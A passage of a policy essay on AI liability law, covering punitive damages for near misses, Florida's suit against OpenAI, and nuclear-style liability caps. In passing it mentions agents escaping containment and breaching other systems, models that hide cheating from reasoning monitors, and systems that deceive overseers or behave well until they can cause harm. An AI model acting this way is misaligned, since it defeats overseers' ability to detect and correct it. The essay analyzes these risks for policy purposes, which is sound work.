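- CP is the claimant's compensatory damages.
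- CT is all the compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP is the "elasticity" of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

An invented criminal record probably has little to do with the chance of a pandemic, so the plumber's EP would be close to zero and he would get almost no punitive damages. The clinical trial participants would get large punitive damages, because a system that deceives its overseers about a small matter might also deceive them about a large one.

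The clinical trial example leaves out the probability of the accident. A $2 billion award matches the risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should be $20 billion. The formula produces this result if juries set CT at the harm the developer could have expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests that juries could add up the harm the system has actually done, which would make the award too small.

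### A $19 billion award

D's catastrophe costs an average of $1 billion a year. D would bear $50 million of that by losing everything it has, and its victims would bear the other $950 million. D has a near miss once every 20 years, so a court would have to add $19 billion (20 times $950 million) to the damages for each one, an amount D can pay at least once.

The table shows what each precaution would save D per year under strict liability. The fixed award stays at $19 billion whatever D does. The adjusted award follows Weil's formula, so it changes when D's precautions change the risks.

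| Precaution | Cost | Saving without punitive damages | Saving with a fixed award | Saving with an adjusted award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P: halves catastrophes and near misses | $300 million | $30 million | $505 million | $505 million |
| Q: halves near misses only | $100 million | $5 million | $480 million | $5 million |

With a fixed award, P saves D as much as it saves society, and D would buy it if P were the only choice. But Q, which prevents no catastrophes, is a better bargain for D. Once Q has halved the number of near misses, adding P would save D only $265 million, less than P costs. The punitive damages would therefore lead D to buy only Q, spending $100 million a year to avoid lawsuits and nothing to avoid the catastrophe.

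Weil's formula can prevent this. Q halves the number of near misses but leaves the $950 million of uncompensated risk unchanged, so the award for each near miss doubles to $38 billion. D pays the same punitive damages on average, and Q saves it only the $5 million of ordinary compensation. P halves both the risk and the number of near misses, so the award stays at $19 billion and D pays it half as often.

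However, the jury would need to know that Q does nothing about catastrophes, and D would presumably describe Q as an important safety measure and cite its falling accident rate as evidence. D's limited assets also restrict how large the adjustment can be. If near misses happened less than about once every 52 years, the award would have to exceed D's $50 billion, and D would again save money by making near misses rarer.

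The elasticity terms affect which accidents D tries hardest to prevent. Suppose half the harm in D's near misses comes from agents that escape its control, with an elasticity of 1, and half comes from other accidents, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Under the formula, D would pay $31.7 billion in punitive damages for an escape that did $200 million of harm, and $6.3 billion for an accident of the other kind that did the same amount of harm.

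### Can a jury price a disaster that didn't happen?

Courts have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate N. Weil proposes that experts list the ways a model could cause one and test the model for each. They would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and the chance that it would happen if so. For example, if there is a 1 in 50 chance that D's model can guide someone through making a pandemic virus, and a 1 in 20 chance that this leads to an outbreak if it can, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Adding up the expected harm from every item on the list gives a minimum estimate of the total, since the experts will have missed some of the ways.

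Weil admits that this is a formidable challenge, but he notes that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. A jury also has an advantage over a regulator because it knows how a particular model failed. These are good points, but a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. To decide whether D should buy P, it only has to know whether the catastrophe costs more than about $590 million a year on average. A jury has to settle on a figure, and the award changes in proportion to it. However, the regulator, unlike the jury, has to know that P exists.

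The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, which would give juries less discretion. Damages would increase with the number of items a case met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that the formula looks arbitrary to him and that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. He would be happy for a legislature to write a better formula into a statute, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

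He also argues that juries don't need to be precise. They already put figures on pain and suffering, and a developer deciding whether to buy a precaution cares about the average award. If some awards are too high and others too low, the errors should cancel out.

That works only if D can pay the high awards. Suppose one jury in ten awarded $190 billion after a near miss and the other nine awarded no punitive damages. The average award would still be $19 billion, but D could never pay more than $50 billion, so it would expect to pay only about $5 billion. P would then save D about $155 million a year, which is too little for D to buy it. Experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophes by a factor of ten or more, so awards could easily vary this much. A legislature could reduce the problem by having one panel of experts estimate the risk for every case that involves the same model.

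### Constitutional limits

D's award would be 95 times the victims' $200 million loss, and the award in Weil's clinical trial would be 200 times the participants' losses. Both would be hard to defend under current constitutional law.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurance company, which Utah's highest court had approved on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and that the limit might be as low as one to one when the compensation is substantial.

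At nine times the victims' losses, D's punitive damages would be $1.8 billion. P would save D $75 million a year, a quarter of what P costs. D wouldn't buy P unless the punitive damages were at least 54 times the compensation, so the proposal fails for D if courts apply the usual ratio.

The Court has left room for exceptions. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages against an oil company that had done only $19,000 of harm, partly because the company's scheme could have cost its target millions if it had succeeded. This seems to help Weil, who also wants to charge defendants for harm that might have happened.

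A 2007 case is less encouraging. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages from Philip Morris, roughly 100 times her compensation. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. It added that the "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the claimant. Nearly all of D's $1 trillion catastrophe would fall on other people, so this rule may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. (The widow's award survived in the end, because Oregon's highest court upheld it on other grounds.)

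Weil thinks a statute might help, because part of the Court's concern is that companies should have fair notice of what they could owe. A published formula would provide that notice, but it might not answer the objection that D would be paying one group of people for a risk to everybody else.

A legislature could avoid that objection by making the $19 billion a civil penalty, payable to the government after a near miss. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a fine is excessive only if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense. The government could argue that a penalty equal to the risk is proportionate by definition, though no court has had to decide whether that is right.

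### Carelessness without recklessness

Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. In California, claimants must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with "oppression, fraud, or malice", which can include consciously disregarding other people's safety.

Some near misses would meet that test. In the 1970s a 13-year-old boy was severely burned when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. The evidence showed that Ford's managers knew the tank was dangerous and could have fixed it cheaply. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, and a California court upheld the smaller award in 1981. If D's own documents showed that its managers knew about the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and rejected P to save money, the victims of a near miss could seek punitive damages on similar grounds.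 But a developer that had honestly underestimated the risk would owe no punitive damages, even if the risk was just as large.

Weil would drop the requirement. He argues that the main reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone doesn't deter enough, which can be true of careful defendants too. Other people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and on that view it seems wrong to punish a company that did nothing shameful. State courts can change the rule, but Weil doubts they will, noting that they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell either. A legislature could make the change for AI alone, but a court would have trouble explaining why its new rule didn't also apply to cars and medicines.

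The idea was still a proposal in 2026, so a legislator who wanted to try it would have no tested model to follow. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February at which Weil would outline it, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan lists a retitled version of Weil's paper as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

### Near misses that never happen or never come to light

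D can expect 50 near misses for every catastrophe, so there is about a 98% chance that a near miss will come first. Real developers may get less warning, because a sufficiently capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage. In that case, there would be no earlier lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages against the developer.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect near misses. But he thinks some dangerous systems will reveal that they are dangerous, because they have narrow goals, don't mind being caught or try to take over before they are able to. He also points out that the damages can work without anyone paying them, as when D buys P because it fears a $19 billion award and no near miss then happens.

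However, this works only if the people making the decision care about an award that may be many years away. Even without P, D has about a 60% chance of getting through a decade with no near miss. An executive who expects to leave in five years might reasonably guess that a successor will face the lawsuit. Weil would add compulsory insurance, so that D would pay for the risk each year through its premiums. That brings back the question of whether any insurer would sell enough cover.

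Punitive damages for a near miss also require someone to sue. People who worry about losing control of AI might well call the Hugging Face breach a near miss, but Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue OpenAI. The prospect of billions of dollars might have changed its mind. But if nobody had suffered any loss, a court would have had no compensatory damages to add punitive damages to.

Developers could also hide near misses, because victims often won't know that a developer's internal tests have linked their accident to something worse. D could offer them $2 billion, ten times their losses, to settle quietly, and still save $17.2 billion. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with a $19 billion award.

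Liability already discourages developers from investigating risks, as Ramakrishnan warns. Weil's proposal could make that worse, because a test that revealed a catastrophic risk would raise N. The "should have known" standard helps a little, but a jury may be unable to tell what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

One solution Ramakrishnan suggests is to charge developers extra for concealment. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe additional damages to the claimant or the government if it hadn't disclosed the incident or hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover it. It would also owe more if it hadn't hired competent independent investigators. These charges would be easier to calculate than Weil's, because a court can establish whether the developer reported an accident without estimating the chance of a pandemic. They could also work alongside his proposal by making near misses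 more likely to reach court.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a company facing a judgment it can't pay may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it. D could survive a $19 billion award, but a rival with $10 billion could not. That rival would have little left to lose while it waited for the verdict, and might rush out its next model.

### Who gets the money

If D's near miss had 95 victims, each would receive an average of about $2.1 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages deter D no matter who receives them, so the victims don't need to keep them all. Weil suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. There is precedent for this kind of split, since Georgia takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases and Oregon takes 70% in general.

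But sharing the award with the fund gives both sides a reason to settle. If the fund took 75%, D's victims would keep about $5 billion after a successful trial, while D would pay $19.2 billion. Both sides would do better to settle privately for $10 billion, and the fund would get nothing. If D expected to settle for that amount, P would save D only $275 million a year, so D wouldn't buy it. The statute would therefore have to give the fund a share of settlements too, or let a public official veto them.

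Most people with routine injuries would get no extra damages, because their injuries have little connection with a catastrophe. Some would try to show a connection. For example, the lawyers for a teenager's family might argue that a chatbot that encouraged him to harm himself despite its training has a flaw that could also lead to disaster. If they succeeded, the family's claim could be worth many times more. But D would fight much harder, and a family that only wanted its $10 million might have to wait years while experts argued about pandemic risk. To avoid this delay, courts could decide compensation first and let the family collect it before the argument about punitive damages began.

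Large awards could also use up money that other claimants need. D would have $30.8 billion left after one near miss, plenty to cover $2 billion of routine injuries a year, but three in quick succession would bankrupt it. Insurance might not help, since some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages.

Bankruptcy law gives routine claimants some protection. When a court liquidates a company, people who are owed compensation generally get paid before anyone collects punitive damages. That would help the plumber if D went bankrupt while it still owed the $19 billion, but not if D had already paid it. A statute could let D pay the punitive part over several years, which would leave more money for routine claimants if D failed in the meantime.

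## Whether both kinds of liability call for the same precautions

Developer D can easily pay for the routine injuries it causes, so ordinary lawsuits give it a good reason to prevent them. If the same precautions also made a catastrophe less likely, it would matter less that D could never pay for one. How much ordinary lawsuits reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how many precautions help prevent both harms and on what those precautions cost.

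### Which precautions help with which harm

Large developers describe most of the measures below in their safety policies or in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

| Precaution | Harm it mainly reduces | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis responses, such as showing a suicide hotline | Routine | They help a user in distress, but someone planning an attack isn't looking for help |
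| Age checks and parental controls | Routine | They protect children, and most people who could carry out a large attack are adults |
| Bias tests | Routine | Unfair scores for job applicants have little to do with weapons or escaping agents |
| Correcting false statements about people | Routine | Each correction protects one person's reputation |
| Refusal training | Both | The same method can teach a model to refuse requests for suicide methods and for weapon designs |
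| Monitoring accounts for misuse | Both | Stalkers and terrorists may both reveal their plans in their chats |
| Incident logs | Both | Staff can trace a failure and fix its cause, whatever damage it did |
| Staged release | Both | Only a few people have access when a bad update or a dangerous new ability comes to light |
| Tests of whether a model can help build weapons | Catastrophic | Few routine injuries involve this ability |
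| Security for a model's weights | Catastrophic | A thief could strip out the safeguards, while most routine injuries come from the official version |
| Containment of internal agents | Mostly catastrophic | An escaped agent could attack critical systems, though it may do smaller damage, as at Hugging Face |

The four shared measures overlap less than they appear to in the table. D needs psychologists to write and grade examples that teach a model to respond well to a suicidal teenager, but it needs biologists to teach the model to refuse a request for help with a virus. The two jobs share software and engineers, but D could do the first very well without starting the second.

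Suppose D has built a monitoring system to identify stalkers and users at risk of suicide, and it provides two-thirds of what precaution P requires. Finishing P would then cost $100 million a year instead of $300 million. But under strict liability P saves D only $30 million a year, so D still wouldn't finish it. The existing system would have to cover nine-tenths of P's cost before D had a financial reason to pay for the rest. The overlap would still help a legislature that wanted to require P, since D would presumably resist less if complying cost $100 million instead of $300 million.

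### What D would buy

Precaution S is the only one on D's list that reduces both kinds of harm. Each year it prevents $500 million of routine injuries and $200 million of expected catastrophic harm. The table shows how much D would save per year from R, S or P if that precaution were the only one available.

| Precaution | Cost | D pays for routine injuries only | D pays for everything, up to $50 billion | D could pay any award |
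| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: halves routine injuries | $400 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| S: reduces both harms | $600 million | $500 million | $510 million | $700 million |
| P: halves catastrophes and near misses | $300 million | Nothing | $30 million | $505 million |

Routine liability is enough to make D buy R but not S, which is worth its cost only to a developer that is liable for both harms. Making D liable for catastrophes too hardly helps, because cutting a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion by one-fifth is worth only $10 million a year. D would buy S only if it had about $500 billion to lose. So the judgment-proof problem can keep a developer from buying a precaution, even one that would reduce routine injuries by half a billion dollars a year.

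S matters less than this suggests, because D can also choose R, and S would then prevent only $250 million of routine injuries. A developer that could pay any award would therefore skip S and buy R and P, leaving society $805 million a year better off after paying for both. Routine liability alone makes D buy R, which provides $600 million of that gain, about three-quarters. The remaining $205 million depends on D also buying P.

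The result would change if the shared precaution, S, cost only $200 million. D would then buy it even with R in place, because it would still save D $260 million. The expected cost of catastrophe to society would fall by $200 million, although D had almost no reason of its own to reduce it. Ordinary lawsuits can therefore make catastrophes less likely, provided that the shared precaution saves the developer more in liability for routine injuries than it costs.

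### When one task draws effort from another

So far, D has treated each precaution as a separate decision. But the same people may have to work on preventing both harms, and then stronger pressure to prevent one could reduce the effort they put into the other.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and only the measured task earns a bonus, the employee gives up bonus pay by spending time on the unmeasured one. The employee shifts toward the measured task, and the employer can end up worse off than if it had paid a flat salary. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and spends less time teaching creative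 thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

In D's case, routine injuries are the measured task, since each lawsuit shows that something went wrong. Suppose D has 200 researchers who can do either kind of safety work. Each researcher can prevent $5 million of harm a year by working on routine injuries, or $8 million of expected harm by working on catastrophes. Before anyone sues, D lets them divide their time equally between the two, and together they prevent $1.3 billion of expected harm a year.

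Then courts start making D pay for routine injuries. Each researcher working to prevent them now saves D $5 million, while each one working to prevent catastrophes saves it only $400,000, because D would pay just 5% of the damages from a catastrophe. If D moves everyone to routine injuries, the researchers prevent $1 billion of harm. D faces fewer lawsuits, but the public bears $300 million more harm than before, and nobody has noticed most of it yet.

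The problem depends on a shortage of qualified researchers. If D could hire another 100 for, say, $1 million each, it would not have to move anyone. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that employees who do the easily measured tasks are not also responsible for those that are hard to measure. D could reserve staff and computing time for its catastrophe team, but its managers would need some reason to keep them reserved when lawsuits became expensive.

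Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He blamed the company's focus on "shiny products". He resigned five months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so fear of chatbot lawsuits is unlikely to have caused the shortage. New products may compete with catastrophe prevention for resources more than routine safety work does.

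Outsiders can't easily tell whether the later suits moved staff or money. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its new models. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a head of preparedness, the job responsible for severe risks, and mentioned both mental health and computer hacking. These announcements suggest that routine safety work grew. Finding out whether that growth took people from work on catastrophes would require comparing staffing and computing budgets from before and after the suits, which a court or regulator could request.

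### Precautions that get in each other's way

Some precautions make another kind of harm more likely, even when a developer has plenty of money and staff.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy. Suppose D has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning serious violence. Its monitoring software catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 50,000 people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users is dangerous. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would put tens of thousands of innocent people under suspicion because of private conversations. But if D reported no one and the 45 went on to kill people, the victims' families could ask why it had said nothing.

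OpenAI has already faced that criticism. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company flagged the account of the alleged Tumbler Ridge shooter in 2025 but didn't alert the police. After the shooting, OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement.

The right response depends partly on what D suspects. Showing a hotline to a user who isn't suicidal does little damage, so D can set a low threshold for it. A visit from the police can do a lot of damage, so D should have a human read the conversation before calling them. A single liability rule can allow for this difference by requiring a reasonable response, but strict liability for every missed warning would push D to report too many people.

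Age checks raise the same issue on a smaller scale, because confirming someone's age often requires an identity document or a photograph of their face. In 2025 hackers got into a company that handled support requests for the chat service Discord and exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the images to appeal a decision about their age.

Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can also discourage honest internal testing. Before an American trial, each side must give the other its relevant documents (a process called discovery). If an engineer writes that a model fails one self-harm test in fifty, a bereaved family may later use that record as evidence against D. A manager might respond by asking for fewer written tests, and D could then miss the early signs of a catastrophe too.

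The law already has a few ways to limit this effect. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A 2005 federal statute lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to safety organizations without having to give them to people who sue, although patients can still get their own medical records. An AI bill could copy that distinction by protecting a developer's analysis of a failure while leaving the chat logs and test results open to claimants. If it protected the test results too, few people could prove a claim for either kind of harm.

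The hardest conflict to detect arises when a precaution removes a warning sign but leaves the danger in place. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that write out their reasoning before they act. When the researchers strongly penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating on a task, the models often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer that trained its agents mainly to avoid embarrassing messages could get the same result, which would leave less evidence for jurors to see and less to warn its own staff.

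### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for precautions against both everyday injuries and catastrophes. Florida filed it on June 1, 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the 83-page complaint also names Altman and includes claims for negligence, defective design, misrepresentation and public nuisance (a harm to public health or comfort). OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about young children's data depended on federal privacy law. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI or Altman is liable.

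On September 28 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would last until the case ends. The table sorts the six orders he wants, as WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* describe them.

| What OpenAI would have to stop | Harm it mainly addresses | Reason |
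| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing new models without independent safeguards and approval | Catastrophic | The reviewers could stop a dangerous model before anyone finished training it |
| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Routine | It would keep children away from the chatbot |
| Collecting data from under-13s without notice to parents and their consent | Routine | It protects children's privacy |
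| Describing ChatGPT as safe or reliable, or failing to warn users | Routine | A warning helps the person who reads it, but not a stranger whom that person attacks |
| Letting ChatGPT present itself as having human feelings, or speak in the first person | Routine | It aims to keep users from becoming attached |
| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Routine | Long conversations can deepen delusions or dependence |

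Five of the six orders concern routine injuries, yet much of the motion is about agents that broke into other people's computers. WPTV's account includes the Hugging Face breach and a June intrusion into an Australian government website, which OpenAI didn't discover until August. Containment failed in both cases, and the delay in discovering the second suggests that the company's logs or monitoring were also inadequate. The order on new models might lead to better containment, since "safeguards" could cover almost anything, but the summaries of the motion don't mention specific controls on agents that OpenAI already runs.

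The development order is also harder to fit to the law. Florida relies on its statute against deceptive and unfair business practices. Uthmeier argues that under this statute the state has to show only that it will probably win, not that the harm would be irreparable. The statute suits a claim that OpenAI misled parents about a product their children use. It is less obvious how OpenAI would deceive a Floridian by training a model that nobody in Florida can buy yet. The state could argue that the training is unfair or creates a public nuisance, but a judge might hesitate to supervise research on either ground. If the judge granted the other five orders and refused this one, OpenAI would have to treat children better but would not have to do anything to prevent a catastrophe.

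The financial penalties would have a similar effect. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation. In a comparable suit, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, according to Tom's Hardware. That many violations would cost $750 million at Florida's maximum. If D faced such a penalty for its treatment of children, it could reduce it by checking ages, but not by buying P.

OpenAI's replies also separate the two kinds of harm. It told Florida that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. OpenAI had announced the pause on the Friday before Florida filed its motion, so the motion didn't cause it. The June lawsuit may have contributed, but the dozens of incidents involving its agents that OpenAI had just disclosed seem a more likely reason.

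Eight more states sued in October, seeking both changes to ChatGPT and limits on AI models that can improve themselves. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by listing parental controls, reminders to take a break and protections for younger users, which all address routine injuries. If the states settle, the companies may find it fairly easy to offer more measures like these and pay a penalty. The states would then have to decide how hard to insist on the limits on self-improving models.

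In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative filed a suit solely to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair-business-practices law, and that Florida's motion was still pending. Suing five companies at once partly answers OpenAI's complaint that safety rules should apply to the whole industry. If only one developer had to stop, its customers could go to a rival with weaker safeguards.

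Florida's motion also shows how litigation could discourage candor about risk. It quotes warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and from a board member, Paul Christiano, who wrote that the company wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It also calls on Altman to accept the injunction because he has said that developers should not train models they can't control. These statements are relevant, and a judge should be able to consider them. But other executives may decide it is safer to say nothing about catastrophic risk, which would leave regulators and juries with less information.

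### Do ordinary lawsuits teach general care?

Supporters of a single regime can point to anesthesia. In the mid-1980s American anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and found that many patients had been harmed because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood became standard. Deaths and serious injuries declined over the following years, although the monitors were new technology and hospitals might have adopted them anyway. Each claim concerned one patient, but together they revealed a weakness that endangered everyone under anesthetic.

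AI suits could work the same way if they make developers slower to release models. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week so that it could launch before Google. If that is true, testers had less time to find every kind of problem, from flattery of delusional users to help with weapons. A company that paid for the resulting injuries might give its testers more time and let them delay a launch. The extra time would be a precaution against both everyday injuries and catastrophes, and no claimant would have to ask for it.

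The oil industry is a less encouraging comparison. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its American refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with a faulty gauge on a tower. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, company executives were on board partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

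Lawsuits can also encourage precautions that protect the defendant more than the public. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the tests and treatments doctors had ordered under the stricter rules apparently did patients little good. A warning at every ChatGPT login could likewise protect OpenAI more than its users, most of whom would soon stop reading it. Precaution Q would be worse, because it would also make D look safer than it was.

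Anesthesia and oil refining differ mainly in whether their small and large accidents had the same causes. Some AI injuries share a cause with possible catastrophes. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This may have endangered suicidal teenagers, and it could also help a persistent attacker. An office agent that deletes files without permission may have the same flaw as one that breaks out of a test environment. Lawsuits over these failures give developers a reason to fix flaws that could contribute to both kinds of harm.

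By contrast, D could halve its routine damages by adding every missing age check and stopping its models from inventing criminal records, yet be no less likely to cause the $1 trillion catastrophe. A regulator or insurer should therefore ask what caused each injury before treating the drop in lawsuits as evidence that D has become safer.

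## Liability caps and pooled funds on the nuclear model

Ordinary lawsuits give developer D a reason to prevent routine injuries but almost none to buy precaution P. Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when a severe reactor accident could have cost far more than the company responsible could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry owes for an accident but requires the industry to arrange the money in advance. Several writers now want a similar law for AI.

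Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act* that Congress originally wanted to ensure that money would be available to the public after an accident and to attract private companies that feared enormous claims.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures. After an accident at a large reactor, the money comes in this order:

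1. **Private insurance.** The owner of each nuclear site must already have the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million.
2. **Payments from the whole industry.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. These "retrospective premiums" add up to $15.0 billion.
3. **A surcharge.** If that isn't enough, each owner may have to pay another 5%. This raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.
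4. **Review by Congress.** The industry owes nothing above that ceiling. Congress has to consider whether to provide more, but the Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

Reactor owners pay into the fund in the second step only after an accident. They pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158.0 million per reactor would take more than six years.

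The Act also directs the cost to the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call channeling. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a leak, the international nuclear treaties let victims claim only against the operator. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023) explains that American law instead leaves state tort law in place but protects anyone else found liable. The supplier could therefore lose in court, but the operator's insurance and the industry fund would pay.

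After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims have to prove that the radiation injured them but not that anyone was careless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, decided that even the accident at Three Mile Island was not severe enough for this rule to apply.

### The record of claims

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance was already available when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend. They replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

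Other claims took much longer, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003. About 2,000 people who blamed the radiation for cancer and other illnesses lost in court, largely because they couldn't show that they had received a high enough dose. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million of cover available at the time of the accident.

No American accident has yet cost enough to draw on the industry's $15.8 billion shared fund, so the record shows that the first $500 million of coverage works well but provides little evidence about the fund. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American law would limit the industry's liability for a similar accident to $47.8 billion.

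### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout wrote the paper as an independent researcher but now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain customers if the law made developers buy insurance.

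Under his proposal, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. Victims could claim only from the developer, which would have to carry insurance, and a cap would limit what it owed. A legislature could define critical occurrences by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The families from the train station would still have to prove that D's model contributed to the attack, and they couldn't sue the tutoring company whose app the attacker used. D's near misses could also count as critical occurrences, even with fewer than 100 victims. That avoids one weakness of the ARCH Act, but courts would have to decide which small accidents "easily could have" become catastrophes.

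Exclusive developer liability shields a deployer from victims' lawsuits even when the deployer controls the danger. The families of the 150 people who died could not sue the power company that saved $2 million by skipping a manual override. A legislature could soften this protection by letting the developer recover money from the deployer afterward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that exclusive liability usually limits only whom victims can sue and doesn't affect such claims between companies.

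Trout also wants insurance to correct for developers' overconfidence. The developers who move fastest may be the ones who most underestimate the danger, and a distant lawsuit won't worry them. With insurance, they would pay a premium every year based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

### A $16 billion cap for developer D

Suppose Congress limits what D owes for a catastrophe to $16 billion. P would then save D an average of $8 million a year on catastrophes (1/2,000 of $16 billion) and, as before, $5 million a year on near misses. The total is $13 million a year, compared with $30 million without a cap. P costs $300 million, so D doesn't buy it with or without the cap.

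| Rule for D's catastrophe | What P saves D per year | Share of a $1 trillion loss that victims could collect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap and no insurance | $30 million | 5% |
| $16 billion cap, which D pays alone | $13 million | 1.6% |
| $16 billion cap, which eight developers share equally | $6 million | 1.6% |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured, with a lower premium if D adopts P | $105 million | 20% |

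The cap therefore reduces deterrence against the $1 trillion catastrophe very little, because D couldn't have paid for most of it anyway. A $50 billion cap wouldn't reduce it at all. But a $16 billion cap does weaken deterrence against disasters that D could afford. Suppose D also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $40 billion disaster, and a $30 million precaution would halve it. Without the cap, the precaution would cut D's expected liability by $40 million a year, so D would buy it. The cap lowers that saving to $16 million, so D would skip it. If the disaster happened, the victims would also go without $24 billion that D could have paid them.

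Trout wants a cap much higher than $16 billion, set well above what developers can pay, with insurance covering the difference. He also suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would only make developers build or release less, not make them more careful. This isn't true of D, which wouldn't buy P unless it faced a loss of about $590 billion. Nobody sells $200 billion of AI insurance, so any fund Congress could set up soon would probably be closer in size to the nuclear one.

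### Who would make D buy P?

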